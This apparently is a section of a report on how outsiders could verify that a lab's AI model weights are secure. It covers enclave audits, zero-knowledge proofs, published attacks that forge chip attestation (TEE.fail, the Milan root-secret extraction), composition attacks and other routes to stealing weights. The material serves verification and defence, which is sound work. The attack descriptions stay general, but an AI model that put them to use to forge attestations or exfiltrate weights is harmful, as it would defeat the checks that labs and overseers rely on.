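They would also have to review the software around it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of enclaves that Meta built to process private messages. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used these files to run extra code inside the enclave, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta fixed 16 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones.

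That experience is relevant to the log check because the lab provides all the program's data. A dishonest lab could craft a log entry that exploits a bug and turns a NO into a YES, so the program has to treat every record as a possible attack.

### Two rounds of pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an auditable enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the small test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Researchers wrote their code using mock versions of the model and the dataset. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it on an AMD processor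 and an NVIDIA H100.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 test in which the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so nearly all the time was spent reaching agreement. It acknowledges that the test did not protect any confidential assets. With real secrets, the two sides would probably have needed much longer.

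In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests that used real secrets from both sides (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. The enclave ran on Google's cloud with a single H100 GPU.

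Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this setup. They had hoped to let each side hide parts of its code while guaranteeing that the hidden parts used only approved functions that couldn't send data out. Gemini relied on too much proprietary code for this, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation.

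AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The arrangement may well be good enough to prevent test questions from accidentally entering Google's training data. It would be much weaker as a check on Google's security, because the company being examined would also run the cloud and vouch for the enclave.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a lab prove the result of a computation on secret data without an enclave. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one version of the data. It then writes the computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows secret values that satisfy them all. Random challenges make a false claim almost certain to fail. For the March check, the log head could be the commitment, and the equations would cover the hashing and the tests on each entry. The records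 would never leave the lab's machines, and anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

The drawback is that a proof takes far longer to make than to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that checking usually takes between milliseconds and seconds. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Another system took two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

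Proving time has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75, partly because it runs on a faster GPU. Sable does not yet hide the weights, but FlashProve, which does provide zero knowledge, takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model uses. At that rate, a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token would need about 5.6 milliseconds per token. Xia and colleagues also list one company's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

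All these figures are for running or training models, so they don't translate directly to checking logs. A month of log entries involves much less data, but hashes and signatures lack the regular matrix arithmetic that makes models comparatively easy to prove. A monthly check could take several hours and still be practical.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave can keep an auditor's questions secret from the lab. The lab has to construct the proof itself, so it must know the test. A proof also can't correct a false record. If a lab could forge a chip's signature, it could log a false measurement and then give the auditor a valid proof that the measurement was on the approved list.

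## Can the hardware's signature be trusted when the lab owns the hardware?

Since October 2025, researchers have published two ways to forge a server chip's attestation reports. One requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. The other requires only software but works on just one generation of AMD processors. A lab that owns its servers could use either method more easily than any thief could.

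### The attackers that chipmakers had in mind

Intel and AMD designed their server enclaves for customers who rent computers in the cloud. Both companies assume that an attacker may control all the ordinary software on the machine. As Rezabek and colleagues explain, memory encryption also defeats simple physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. But both companies exclude from their threat models anyone who tampers with the hardware while it is running, and they rely on the data centre to keep such people out.

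*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls the result a blind spot, because attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Most cloud customers can tolerate the risk, because a cloud company gains little by attacking its own servers and could lose a great deal of business if anyone found out.

A lab that runs its models in its own data centre has physical access to the machines, though physical security may keep thieves out. An auditor who accepts an attestation report from that data centre is relying on the chip to resist attacks by its owner, which the chipmaker never promised it would do.

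### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a device they built that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. It cost under $1,000, using parts from second-hand markets, while earlier researchers had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. The team thinks hobbyists could build one.

The recorded data is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognise when a value repeats and, in some programs, work out a secret from the pattern without breaking the encryption. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. It came with a redesign that raised the memory an enclave system could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

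On fully patched Intel machines with Intel's "UpToDate" status, the team recovered the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. With that key, the team could sign a report containing any measurement they liked, on a computer with no enclave running.

The AMD result was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside an AMD enclave, but did not recover AMD's attestation key. Ciphertext Hiding, AMD's newest defence against this kind of leak, was switched on at the time.

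NVIDIA's GPU attestation also failed because it depends on the CPU's enclave, SecurityWeek reported, although nobody extracted a GPU's key. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they could present another computer's GPU report as their own. They then ran applications, including a chat interface for a language model, without enclave protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The defence described earlier, in which the CPU's enclave collects the GPU's report and includes it in its own report, works only if nobody can forge the CPU's signature.

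They also tested a blockchain network that closely parallels a lab's key service. Its servers all share one master key, which each server keeps in an enclave. They extracted a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without needing to forge an attestation. A lab that sends the same data key to 500 servers is similarly exposed.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is mildly reassuring about thieves, but it is weak evidence about dishonest owners, because a lab that attacked its own server would leave no victim to report it.

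### The Milan result

The separate signing keys that AMD chips have for each firmware version, mentioned earlier, all come from one root secret, which the chip hashes repeatedly. In simplified form:

```
secret for version v = root secret, hashed (255 − v) times
```

Version 5 receives the root secret hashed 250 times, and version 7 receives it hashed 248 times. Hashing version 7's secret twice more produces version 5's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 7's secret from version 5's. An attacker who breaks version 5 should therefore be unable to sign a report that claims to come from version 7.

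This protection fails if anyone obtains the root secret itself. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did so on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They used a weakness AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor under old firmware, and that code exploited a second weakness to recover the root secret. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, so a verifier who insists on the latest version gets no protection on these chips.

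Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the server's software and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which data centres can often do remotely. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker. The lab itself or a rogue administrator might have this level of access, and neither would have to open the server's case.

### How Intel and AMD responded

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail in its current chips. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, as the company did after two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigations.

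| Finding | Processors | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Physical access | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Physical access | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Milan root secret, May 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD: no action necessary |

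Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. The researchers recommend software changes to hide the patterns, but these changes are likely to add substantial overhead. They expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

A chipmaker can still respond to an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, and the company released updates for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

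AMD and the researchers disagree more sharply about Milan. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first of the two weaknesses as a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on later firmware. Shen and Qin reproduce an April 2026 reply in which AMD saw no need to act on the theft of the root secret, because an attacker would have to exploit the older weakness first.

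AMD's argument is reasonable when a server's operator wants to keep it secure, but much weaker when the operator is the suspect. An owner can reinstall the old firmware because the chip's permanent boot program does not prevent it. The versioned keys were supposed to reveal such a machine to a verifier, but they fail to once the owner has the root secret. An auditor's safest course is probably to refuse reports from Milan chips. Refusing every chip affected by TEE.fail would be far harder, since Chuang and colleagues believe their results affect nearly all server enclaves on sale.

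### What a forged report is worth to a lab and to a thief

Suppose a lab has agreed to run its key service in an enclave, using an audited program that logs every key release, but secretly runs an altered version that omits some entries. When the auditor sends a nonce, the lab uses an attestation key extracted from the hardware to sign a report containing that nonce and the approved program's measurement. The report passes every check. The lab could forge a verdict from an auditable enclave in the same way, without running the checking program.

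Faking a whole fleet of protected servers would be harder than faking one, because 500 forged reports signed with one key would all identify the same chip. But a lab that wants to hide a few releases of keys may need to fake only one server.

A thief would forge a report for a different reason, to get the data key that decrypts a stolen weights file. Instead of attacking one of the lab's servers, he can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home, and send the lab's key service a forged report with an approved measurement and his own transport key. If the approvers have authorised every machine with that measurement, the key service will send him the data key. The log will record the release, but the entry may look like an ordinary restart.

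The lab can block this theft by releasing keys only to chips on a list it keeps. The thief's server isn't on the list, and he can't give his server another chip's identity. He would have to attack a listed machine, which for TEE.fail means bringing the equipment into a guarded building. The list doesn't constrain the lab, because the lab already has the listed machines.

### Tying a chip to a known data centre

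**Proof of Cloud** is evidence that a machine belongs to a particular data centre operator. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel servers that combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM whose certificate comes from the operator. Both reports cover some of the same start-up measurements, and the CPU's report also includes a hash of the TPM's signing key. If a lab combined a CPU report from its own building with a TPM report from a machine in a reputable cloud, the two would not match.

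The security proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's signature. Someone who has already extracted a CPU key might rent a machine in the right data centre and forge a CPU report that matches the machine's TPM. A verifier should therefore also check the chip's identity against the operator's own list.

Google already publishes such a list. A verifier can take the chip identifier that accompanies an Intel report and look it up in Google's public registry to check whether the machine is in a Google data centre, according to Flashbots, a blockchain research company that has added this check to its software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* states that the record also gives the machine's physical zone and the date when Google last set up its attestation certificates.

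These checks require the verifier to trust the data centre's operator as well as the chipmaker. Rezabek and colleagues treat the operator as a disinterested third party that has more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from an attack. This assumption is plausible if the lab rents servers from an unrelated cloud company and the lab's staff have no physical access to them. It is less plausible if the cloud company owns the lab or has invested heavily in it, and it fails if the lab owns the data centre. A rival state might not regard any cloud company in the lab's country as disinterested.

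The evidence can also go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a colluding operator could move an approved machine to another building, where it would keep producing valid proofs until its endorsement expired or the operator updated its records.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, described in Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), tries to avoid depending on a single operator by keeping a shared, append-only registry of chips and their locations. Several independent organisations run the registry and vote on new entries. Members may witness a machine in person or attach radio tags that reveal tampering. A similar registry for AI servers could include machines that a lab owns, provided the witnesses were independent of the lab. Sakurai considers the process costly. A public map of where a lab keeps its weights would also help thieves. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and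 Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a chip is in an approved data centre without revealing which one.

### Endorsement by the owner

The owner can also sign a statement that a chip belongs to it. In TEE Anchor, an organisation reads each chip's built-in identifier from evidence that the chipmaker has signed, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier runs the usual attestation and checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

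The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, whereas Rezabek and colleagues needed 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a report from a TPM. TEE Anchor works with both Intel and AMD processors.

Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The scheme is at an early stage. The profile is a draft from July 2026. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced a first version of the supporting tool, which could extract machine identities but apparently could not yet produce signed endorsements.

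AMD's alternative signing key for cloud companies is also an endorsement, because it identifies the company. Shen and Qin note that this key reaches the machine through a channel protected by the chip's own key. It therefore offers no independent protection on Milan chips.

All these schemes help a lab's key service reject a thief's server. They do much less for someone who suspects the lab, because the verifier has to trust the owner's physical security. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the lab under investigation owns the hardware, its endorsement amounts to a promise not to attack that hardware.

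The endorsements could still be useful as a declaration. If a lab gives an auditor a signed list of its chips in January, a report from an unlisted chip in March needs an explanation. The auditor could also compare the list with purchase records. Any organisation can issue certificates with TEE Anchor, so an auditor could inspect each machine and then issue them instead of the lab. The verifier would then be trusting the auditor's inspection, which can show only the machine's condition on that day.

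### Inspections and seals

The SL5 draft standard requires labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want these tests to confirm that the chip keeps the host computer out of its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. They also call for physical inspections before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

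Those measures protect a lab from a supplier, or from a spy who tampers with a shipment. To check the lab itself, the auditor would have to choose the sample and supervise the tests. The verifier would then have to trust the inspectors, their equipment and the random selection.

Sampling works best against widespread tampering. If a lab has altered 100 of its 10,000 servers, an auditor who inspects 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the lab has altered only one server, the chance falls to 3%. An auditor should therefore inspect every machine that runs the key service or a checking program, and sample the rest.

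A lab could attach a device to a memory slot, record the traffic, extract the key and remove the device before the inspectors arrive, leaving the chip unchanged. Inspectors would need a way to tell whether anyone had opened the machine between visits.

A tamper-responsive enclosure could provide that. Its sensors detect attempts to open it, and it can then erase the secret keys inside. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection around the chip's computing cores and memory as well as its key storage, because the weights have to be readable wherever the chip computes with them. They also want chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a back door built into the chip would bypass the other protections.

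A sealed enclosure is probably the most useful of the remedies discussed here against a dishonest owner, because it addresses the owner's physical access. It works only if the lab can't open the enclosure, switch off the sensors or replace the unit with a copy. An auditor would have to install the seals, or at least verify them, and attend repairs. The verifier then has to trust the auditor and the enclosure's maker. A seal around the memory wouldn't stop the Milan attack, which needs only software.

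Apple controls the manufacture, installation and operation of the servers for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe that this arrangement doesn't let an independent party verify the hardware. The arrangement may protect Apple's customers very well, but an auditor who suspected Apple would have to take the company's word about the hardware.

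### Using more than one maker

A verifier could require evidence from chips made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product isn't enough to deceive it. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to network encryption, requiring every connection between two SL5 facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. This is in line with a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency. They don't extend the rule to attestation, but the monthly check of a key-release log could follow it. The same program would run on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the auditor would accept a YES only if both machines produced it.

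The verifier would then need to trust only that at least one maker had protected its attestation keys, a weaker assumption than trusting either maker alone. But the lab would own both machines, and the makers' protections might not fail independently. TEE.fail exploited the same kind of memory encryption on both makers' processors, though it yielded an attestation key only on Intel's. An owner who paired a Milan chip with a vulnerable Intel chip would have a known way to forge each signature.

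Extra hardware can also bring new weaknesses. Sakurai objects to TPM-based schemes partly because researchers have found attacks on TPMs that need no physical access.

Using hardware from two makers helps less with keeping the weights secret, because one compromised machine is enough to leak the data, as it is when audits are repeated on several makers' enclaves. A lab could split the decryption key between the machines so that neither can release it alone, but a thief could still take the complete key from a server that runs the model.

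Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach favour a longer-term change that would let outsiders examine the chip's design and depend less on its maker. They suggest, among other things, deriving the root key from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture, so the maker would not have to put a secret into the chip. This wouldn't by itself stop an owner from observing the memory traffic.

### What current AI chips still lack

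Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps between today's AI chips and what SL5 would require. One is the exclusion of physical attacks. Another is that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation relies on a CPU enclave to keep the host out of the GPU's memory and to verify code, whereas the draft standard requires the AI chip to control access to its own memory, even when the host computer is compromised. AI chips would also authenticate one another directly. An attacker who forged a CPU's report would then have to defeat the AI chip as well.

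Current chips also lack a defence against **composition attacks**, which combine permitted operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy part of the weights into a temporary area, and another might send that area's contents to the host. Each has a legitimate use, and a signature check would accept both, but together they export the weights.

The draft mentions two possible solutions. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the CPU from the set of trusted components and has the AI chip's firmware attest to the order of its tasks. A lab could also merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that the larger operations can't leak data, alone or combined. The second option needs no help from the chipmaker but may complicate the lab's software. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either would be practical for everything labs do with weights,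 including training and research.

New security features take years to design into a chip, and labs can't add them after delivery. The group behind the draft wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it lists as an open question whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

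## Can this evidence show that the weights have not been stolen?

Logs and attestation alone cannot show that nobody has stolen a model's weights. They provide evidence about the machines they cover, but a stolen copy may be on a machine that nobody monitors, and copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. An outsider can still use the evidence to judge how likely a theft is, but how much it should change that judgement depends on how much the logs and attestation cover.

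### Why no record can rule out another copy

Suppose two labs have identical servers, software and keys. In January, an engineer at the second lab copied its unencrypted weights to a portable drive. The lab encrypted the weights and started its key service in February, and from then on both labs produce matching attestation reports, log entries and log heads. An auditor who has only this evidence cannot tell the labs apart, so any test that clears the first lab also clears the second. A better log would not help, because nothing in the second lab's log is false or missing.

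Cryptographers have studied the same problem in data storage. In *Proving Erasure*, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) ask whether a company that stores someone's data can prove that it has deleted it. The company can't prove this for ordinary data, because copying leaves no trace and it may have kept a secret backup. Broadbent and Islam point out in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) that encrypting the data first doesn't help, since anyone can copy the encrypted version too. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) starts from the same impossibility.

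All three papers turn to quantum physics for a solution, because reading quantum data can disturb it. In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's scheme, the owner scatters secret "trap" bits through a message and encodes them differently from the rest. A spy can't tell which bits are traps, and reading a trap as if it were part of the message scrambles it. To prove deletion, the company measures every bit as if it were a trap. This destroys the message, and the owner checks the trap values against her list. A spy who has read k traps goes undetected with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, or about one in a thousand for ten traps. The scheme is imperfect because a spy who reads a single bit will usually go undetected.

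These schemes don't help much with weights, because they rely on the owner encoding the data before giving it to a party she distrusts. A lab creates its own weights on chips that store ordinary bits, and it may have had months to copy them before an auditor arrives.

The problem would be smaller if the weights had never been readable outside observed systems, for example if the lab had trained the model in enclaves from the start. Any copy would then have left through a program, chip or cable that the auditor could identify. She would still have to check whether the evidence would have revealed a theft by each route.

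### Which thefts the evidence would catch

RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors is a good starting list of ways to steal weights. The table below groups them into RAND's nine categories, with the number of vectors in brackets. It assumes that the lab encrypts the weights, releases the key only to machines that pass attestation, keeps a witnessed log of key releases, and uses chips whose signatures nobody can forge. The sorting into columns is approximate, because RAND did not rate its vectors against attestation and logs, and the same vector can fall in different columns depending on which machine the attacker reaches.

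| Category | Attestation-gated key release would block | A log would record | Neither would touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Malicious software outside the enclave; an altered serving program | The altered program's refused request for the key | A flaw in the approved program, exploited after start-up |
| Stolen credentials (4) | A thief's own computer requesting the key with a real password | Approvals signed with a stolen key, which look genuine | A login to a research machine where the weights are readable |
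| Broken access controls (4) | A false identity without a valid hardware report | Key releases that the broken controls allowed | Use of the master key outside the key service |
| Ways around the main defences (3) | Opening the encrypted file on an unapproved machine | Restoring an encrypted backup through the key service | Readable backups, forgotten checkpoints, copies older than the system |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Tampered machine-learning software with a changed hash | The key release, but not what users then asked the model | Reconstruction of the model from its answers |
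| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Use of an intercepted encrypted file on another machine | Little or nothing | Side channels that leak a key |
| Physical access (7) | Reading the weights from a stolen disk | A new key release after someone restarts a machine | Reading the weights from a chip in use |
| Supply chain (3) | Firmware or software that differs from the approved version | The approval of each new version, including a bad one | A back door that the reviewer missed |
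| Human intelligence (5) | An insider's attempt to run a program of her own | Who approved each key release | An insider's export through an approved program; a readable copy that managers hand over |

Every row has an entry in the last column. RAND warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. Some entries matter less to an outsider. For example, RAND's most extreme physical attack is a military takeover of the data centre, which people would notice without a log.

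Old copies and backups are probably the most mundane danger. In RAND's examples, someone stole a laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and serving personnel, attackers found Uber's user data in backups outside its production systems, and a Heathrow employee dropped a USB stick in the street with the airport's security plans on it, unencrypted. For weights, RAND mentions leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary. A key service that the lab installs later has no record of these copies.

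Flaws in approved code can stay hidden for years. RAND cites a finding that after an exploit developer discovers an unknown flaw, the median time until an outsider detects it is five years. It also describes LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw from January 2024 that let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another had left in the chip's memory. Neither the measurement nor the log of key releases would reveal an attack on an approved program through such a flaw.

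A side channel might leak the data key that decrypts the weights, because the key is only 32 bytes. RAND describes researchers who recovered decryption keys from outside a room, using electrical signals and $3,000 of equipment. Many of RAND's experts doubted that a side channel could leak a whole set of weights, because side channels are slow and the file is enormous. But a thief who had the data key could copy the encrypted file from ordinary storage and would never have to contact the key service.

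An attacker can also imitate a model without taking the file, by collecting many of the model's answers and training a new model on them, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and says they extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with American models. The machines that served those answers could all have passed attestation. A log of key releases would not show the distillation, but a log of customers' queries might.

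Distillation produces a model that behaves like the original but has different weights. Extraction, which tries to recover the original weights from the model's answers, is harder to assess. RAND reports that researchers recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through normal customer access, but its experts' views on extracting a full model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

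### How permitted steps add up to a theft

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows that a trusted employee can steal trade secrets with everyday tools. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He took documents rather than weights, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they were about AI chip technology and he wanted them for a start-up in China.

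Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* describes how Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 1,000 files. The article quotes the indictment as saying that this method "helped Ding evade immediate detection by Google". Opening a file, taking notes and making a PDF are all normal office work, and a log that recorded each of them separately might not have looked suspicious.

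The composition attacks mentioned earlier do the same with approved software. Suppose a lab wants to export diagnostic data without revealing a stored value, 42. One program adds a random number, 85, and keeps the last two digits of the sum:

```
42 + 85 = 127  ->  27
```

Anyone who sees only 27 learns nothing, because the stored value could be any number from 0 to 99. A second program exports the random number, 85, so that engineers can reproduce the test. Anyone who sees only 85 also learns nothing, but someone who has both numbers can subtract one from the other and recover 42. A reviewer who examined each program separately would have correctly judged each one harmless.

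RAND points out that a program that reads only one weight at a time can be run repeatedly until it has read them all. It similarly warns about letting engineers run the model with a scoring rule they choose, because the scores can gradually reveal the weights.

There are soon too many combinations to review each one. With 20 approved programs, there are 380 ways to run two different ones in order, and 6,840 ways to run three. A reviewer therefore has to consider what an engineer could learn from all the permitted outputs together, over her whole period of access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the related demand that a model's owner be able to audit the path the weights take through the approved software, as well as confirm which software is running.

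The log would also have to cover every operation, not just every key release, and someone would have to review the operations' combined effect. Another approach is to cap the amount of data that can leave, which doesn't require anyone to predict which combinations of operations are harmful.

### What a clean log is worth

A log with no sign of theft is still evidence that the weights have not been stolen. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has stolen a lab's weights. Suppose also that the log never raises a false alarm and would have caught 40% of thefts. If the log shows no sign of theft, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 3%.

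Picture 10,000 labs like this one. Thieves have stolen the weights of 500 of them. The logs catch 200 of those thefts and miss 300. The other 9,500 labs have clean logs because nothing happened, so there are 9,800 clean logs in total, and 300 of them belong to labs that have lost their weights:

```
300 / 9,800 = 3.1%
```

The clean log has lowered the chance of theft from 5% to about 3.1%. If the log would have caught 95% of thefts, it would miss only 25, and the chance would fall much further:

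```
25 / 9,525 = 0.26%
```

In general, if p is the chance of theft before looking at the log and c is the share of thefts that the log would catch, the chance after seeing a clean log is

```
p(1 - c) / ( p(1 - c) + (1 - p) )
```

| Share of thefts the log would catch | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 1.2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why coverage matters. A clean log looks the same whether it would have caught 40% of thefts or 95%, and its entries can't be used to tell which figure is right because missed thefts leave no entries. An outsider who considers the two figures equally likely should put the chance of theft at about 1.7%, nearly all of it from the possibility that coverage is only 40%.

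The share of machines with good logs is also a poor guide to the share of thefts that would be detected. If nine out of ten servers with the weights have complete logs, a thief who picks a server at random is caught 90% of the time, but one who knows which server lacks complete logs will use that server. Capable attackers study their targets, so the chance of detecting a state agency could be close to zero even when the chance of detecting an opportunist is high. A second year of log entries showing no theft adds little evidence if the same gap in logging remains.

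All this assumes that the lab passes on what the log records. Suppose instead that the log records 95% of thefts but labs hide 40% of those. Out of 500 thefts, the log misses 25 and records 475, of which labs hide 190, so 215 of 9,715 apparently clean logs come from labs whose weights have been stolen. That is 2.2%, more than eight times the figure for honest labs with the same equipment. Witnessed log heads and an independently controlled verifier make it harder to hide a recorded theft, but they don't reveal the 25 that the log missed.

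### What the evidence is good for

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf call the kind of protection they study "more an alarm bell than a lock". Logs are similar, and can be useful even when they can't prove that the weights haven't been stolen.

Logs help deter theft. RAND wants labs at SL3 to tell employees that the lab monitors their use of the weights, to discourage disloyal employees from stealing them. This should work best on people who expect to stay in the country and keep their careers, and will do less to stop a foreign agent who plans to leave before anyone reads the log.

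After a leak, a log can narrow the list of suspects. Suppose a copy of a lab's model turns up abroad in September, and investigators find that its weights match the version the lab saved on 12 May. According to the log, the key for that version went to 14 machines, with approvals from six people, before the lab destroyed the key on 2 June. The investigators can start with those machines and people. If they can rule out all 14 machines, they have learned that someone had a copy or a key outside the logged system.

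The same records help to date the theft. In this example, the thief can't have copied the file before 12 May, because it didn't exist yet. If he used the logged system, he probably copied it before 2 June. Such dates matter because, as RAND notes, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A lab that knows when the intruder got in can work out which other models he could have reached. Because witnesses signed the log heads at the time, the lab also can't secretly change the dates to make its response look faster.

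A lab could also watermark its weights by making small, harmless changes that differ from copy to copy. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf observe that watermarks can identify the source of a leak, but only after the leaked data have surfaced. Watermarks would not help against a government that keeps its copy secret.

Logs can also expose false statements. If a lab tells a regulator that 20 people could approve access to its weights, and the log contains valid approvals from 34, the lab has to explain the difference. It can refuse to open the log, but it can't later produce an altered version that matches the witnessed log heads. Because its public claims about weight security could later be checked against records it no longer fully controls, the lab has a reason to be careful about what it says, even if nobody is checking at the time.

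Perhaps the largest benefit is that theft or deception requires more people. On an ordinary server, one administrator can copy the weights and delete the record. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and doesn't allow anyone to work alone where the weights are kept. RAND's SL4 benchmark adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect. The delay gives employees time to notice if an attacker has broken into several of their computers and used them to propose and approve a change overnight.

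A lab that wanted to run an undeclared copy would need people to create the second key, set up the servers and keep them out of the records. If each person involved had a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, two people would keep the secret about 90% of the time and ten people about 60% of the time. Real conspirators choose one another for loyalty, so the true chance of a leak may be lower, but it still rises with each person the lab has to involve.

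### Estimating coverage from outside the log

An outsider can't estimate coverage from the number of past thefts that logs have detected, because nobody knows how many they missed. Government experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Three other kinds of evidence seem practical for estimating coverage.

The first is an inventory, in which an auditor compares the lab's list of machines with purchase records, electricity use and a network scan. Suppose the lab declares 480 machines that can open the weights, and the auditor's own search finds 60 such machines, 57 of which are on the list. That suggests the list covers about 95% of the machines, and that there are about 505 in total. The auditor can check the keys in a similar way, by searching storage for large encrypted files and asking the lab to show which declared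 key opens each one. A file that no declared key opens would need an explanation, and might reveal an undeclared key such as K-15.

This estimate is reliable only if the lab's list and the auditor's search miss different things. Both would miss a drive kept at an engineer's home. Baker and colleagues have an easier problem because they propose looking for undeclared computing on thousands of chips over several months, which is hard to hide. Someone can store a stolen file on a few drives and not run it until much later. An inventory of machines is therefore better evidence of where a model is running than of where copies of it are stored.

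A lab can measure detection more directly by staging thefts. RAND's SL4 benchmark has a lab place software beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, which some call blue-dye testing. Testers also try to smuggle data out by hand. One expert told RAND that classified networks that run such tests had unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. Those networks are supposed to have no connection to the internet, so a lab that has never run the tests probably shouldn't assume it would do better.

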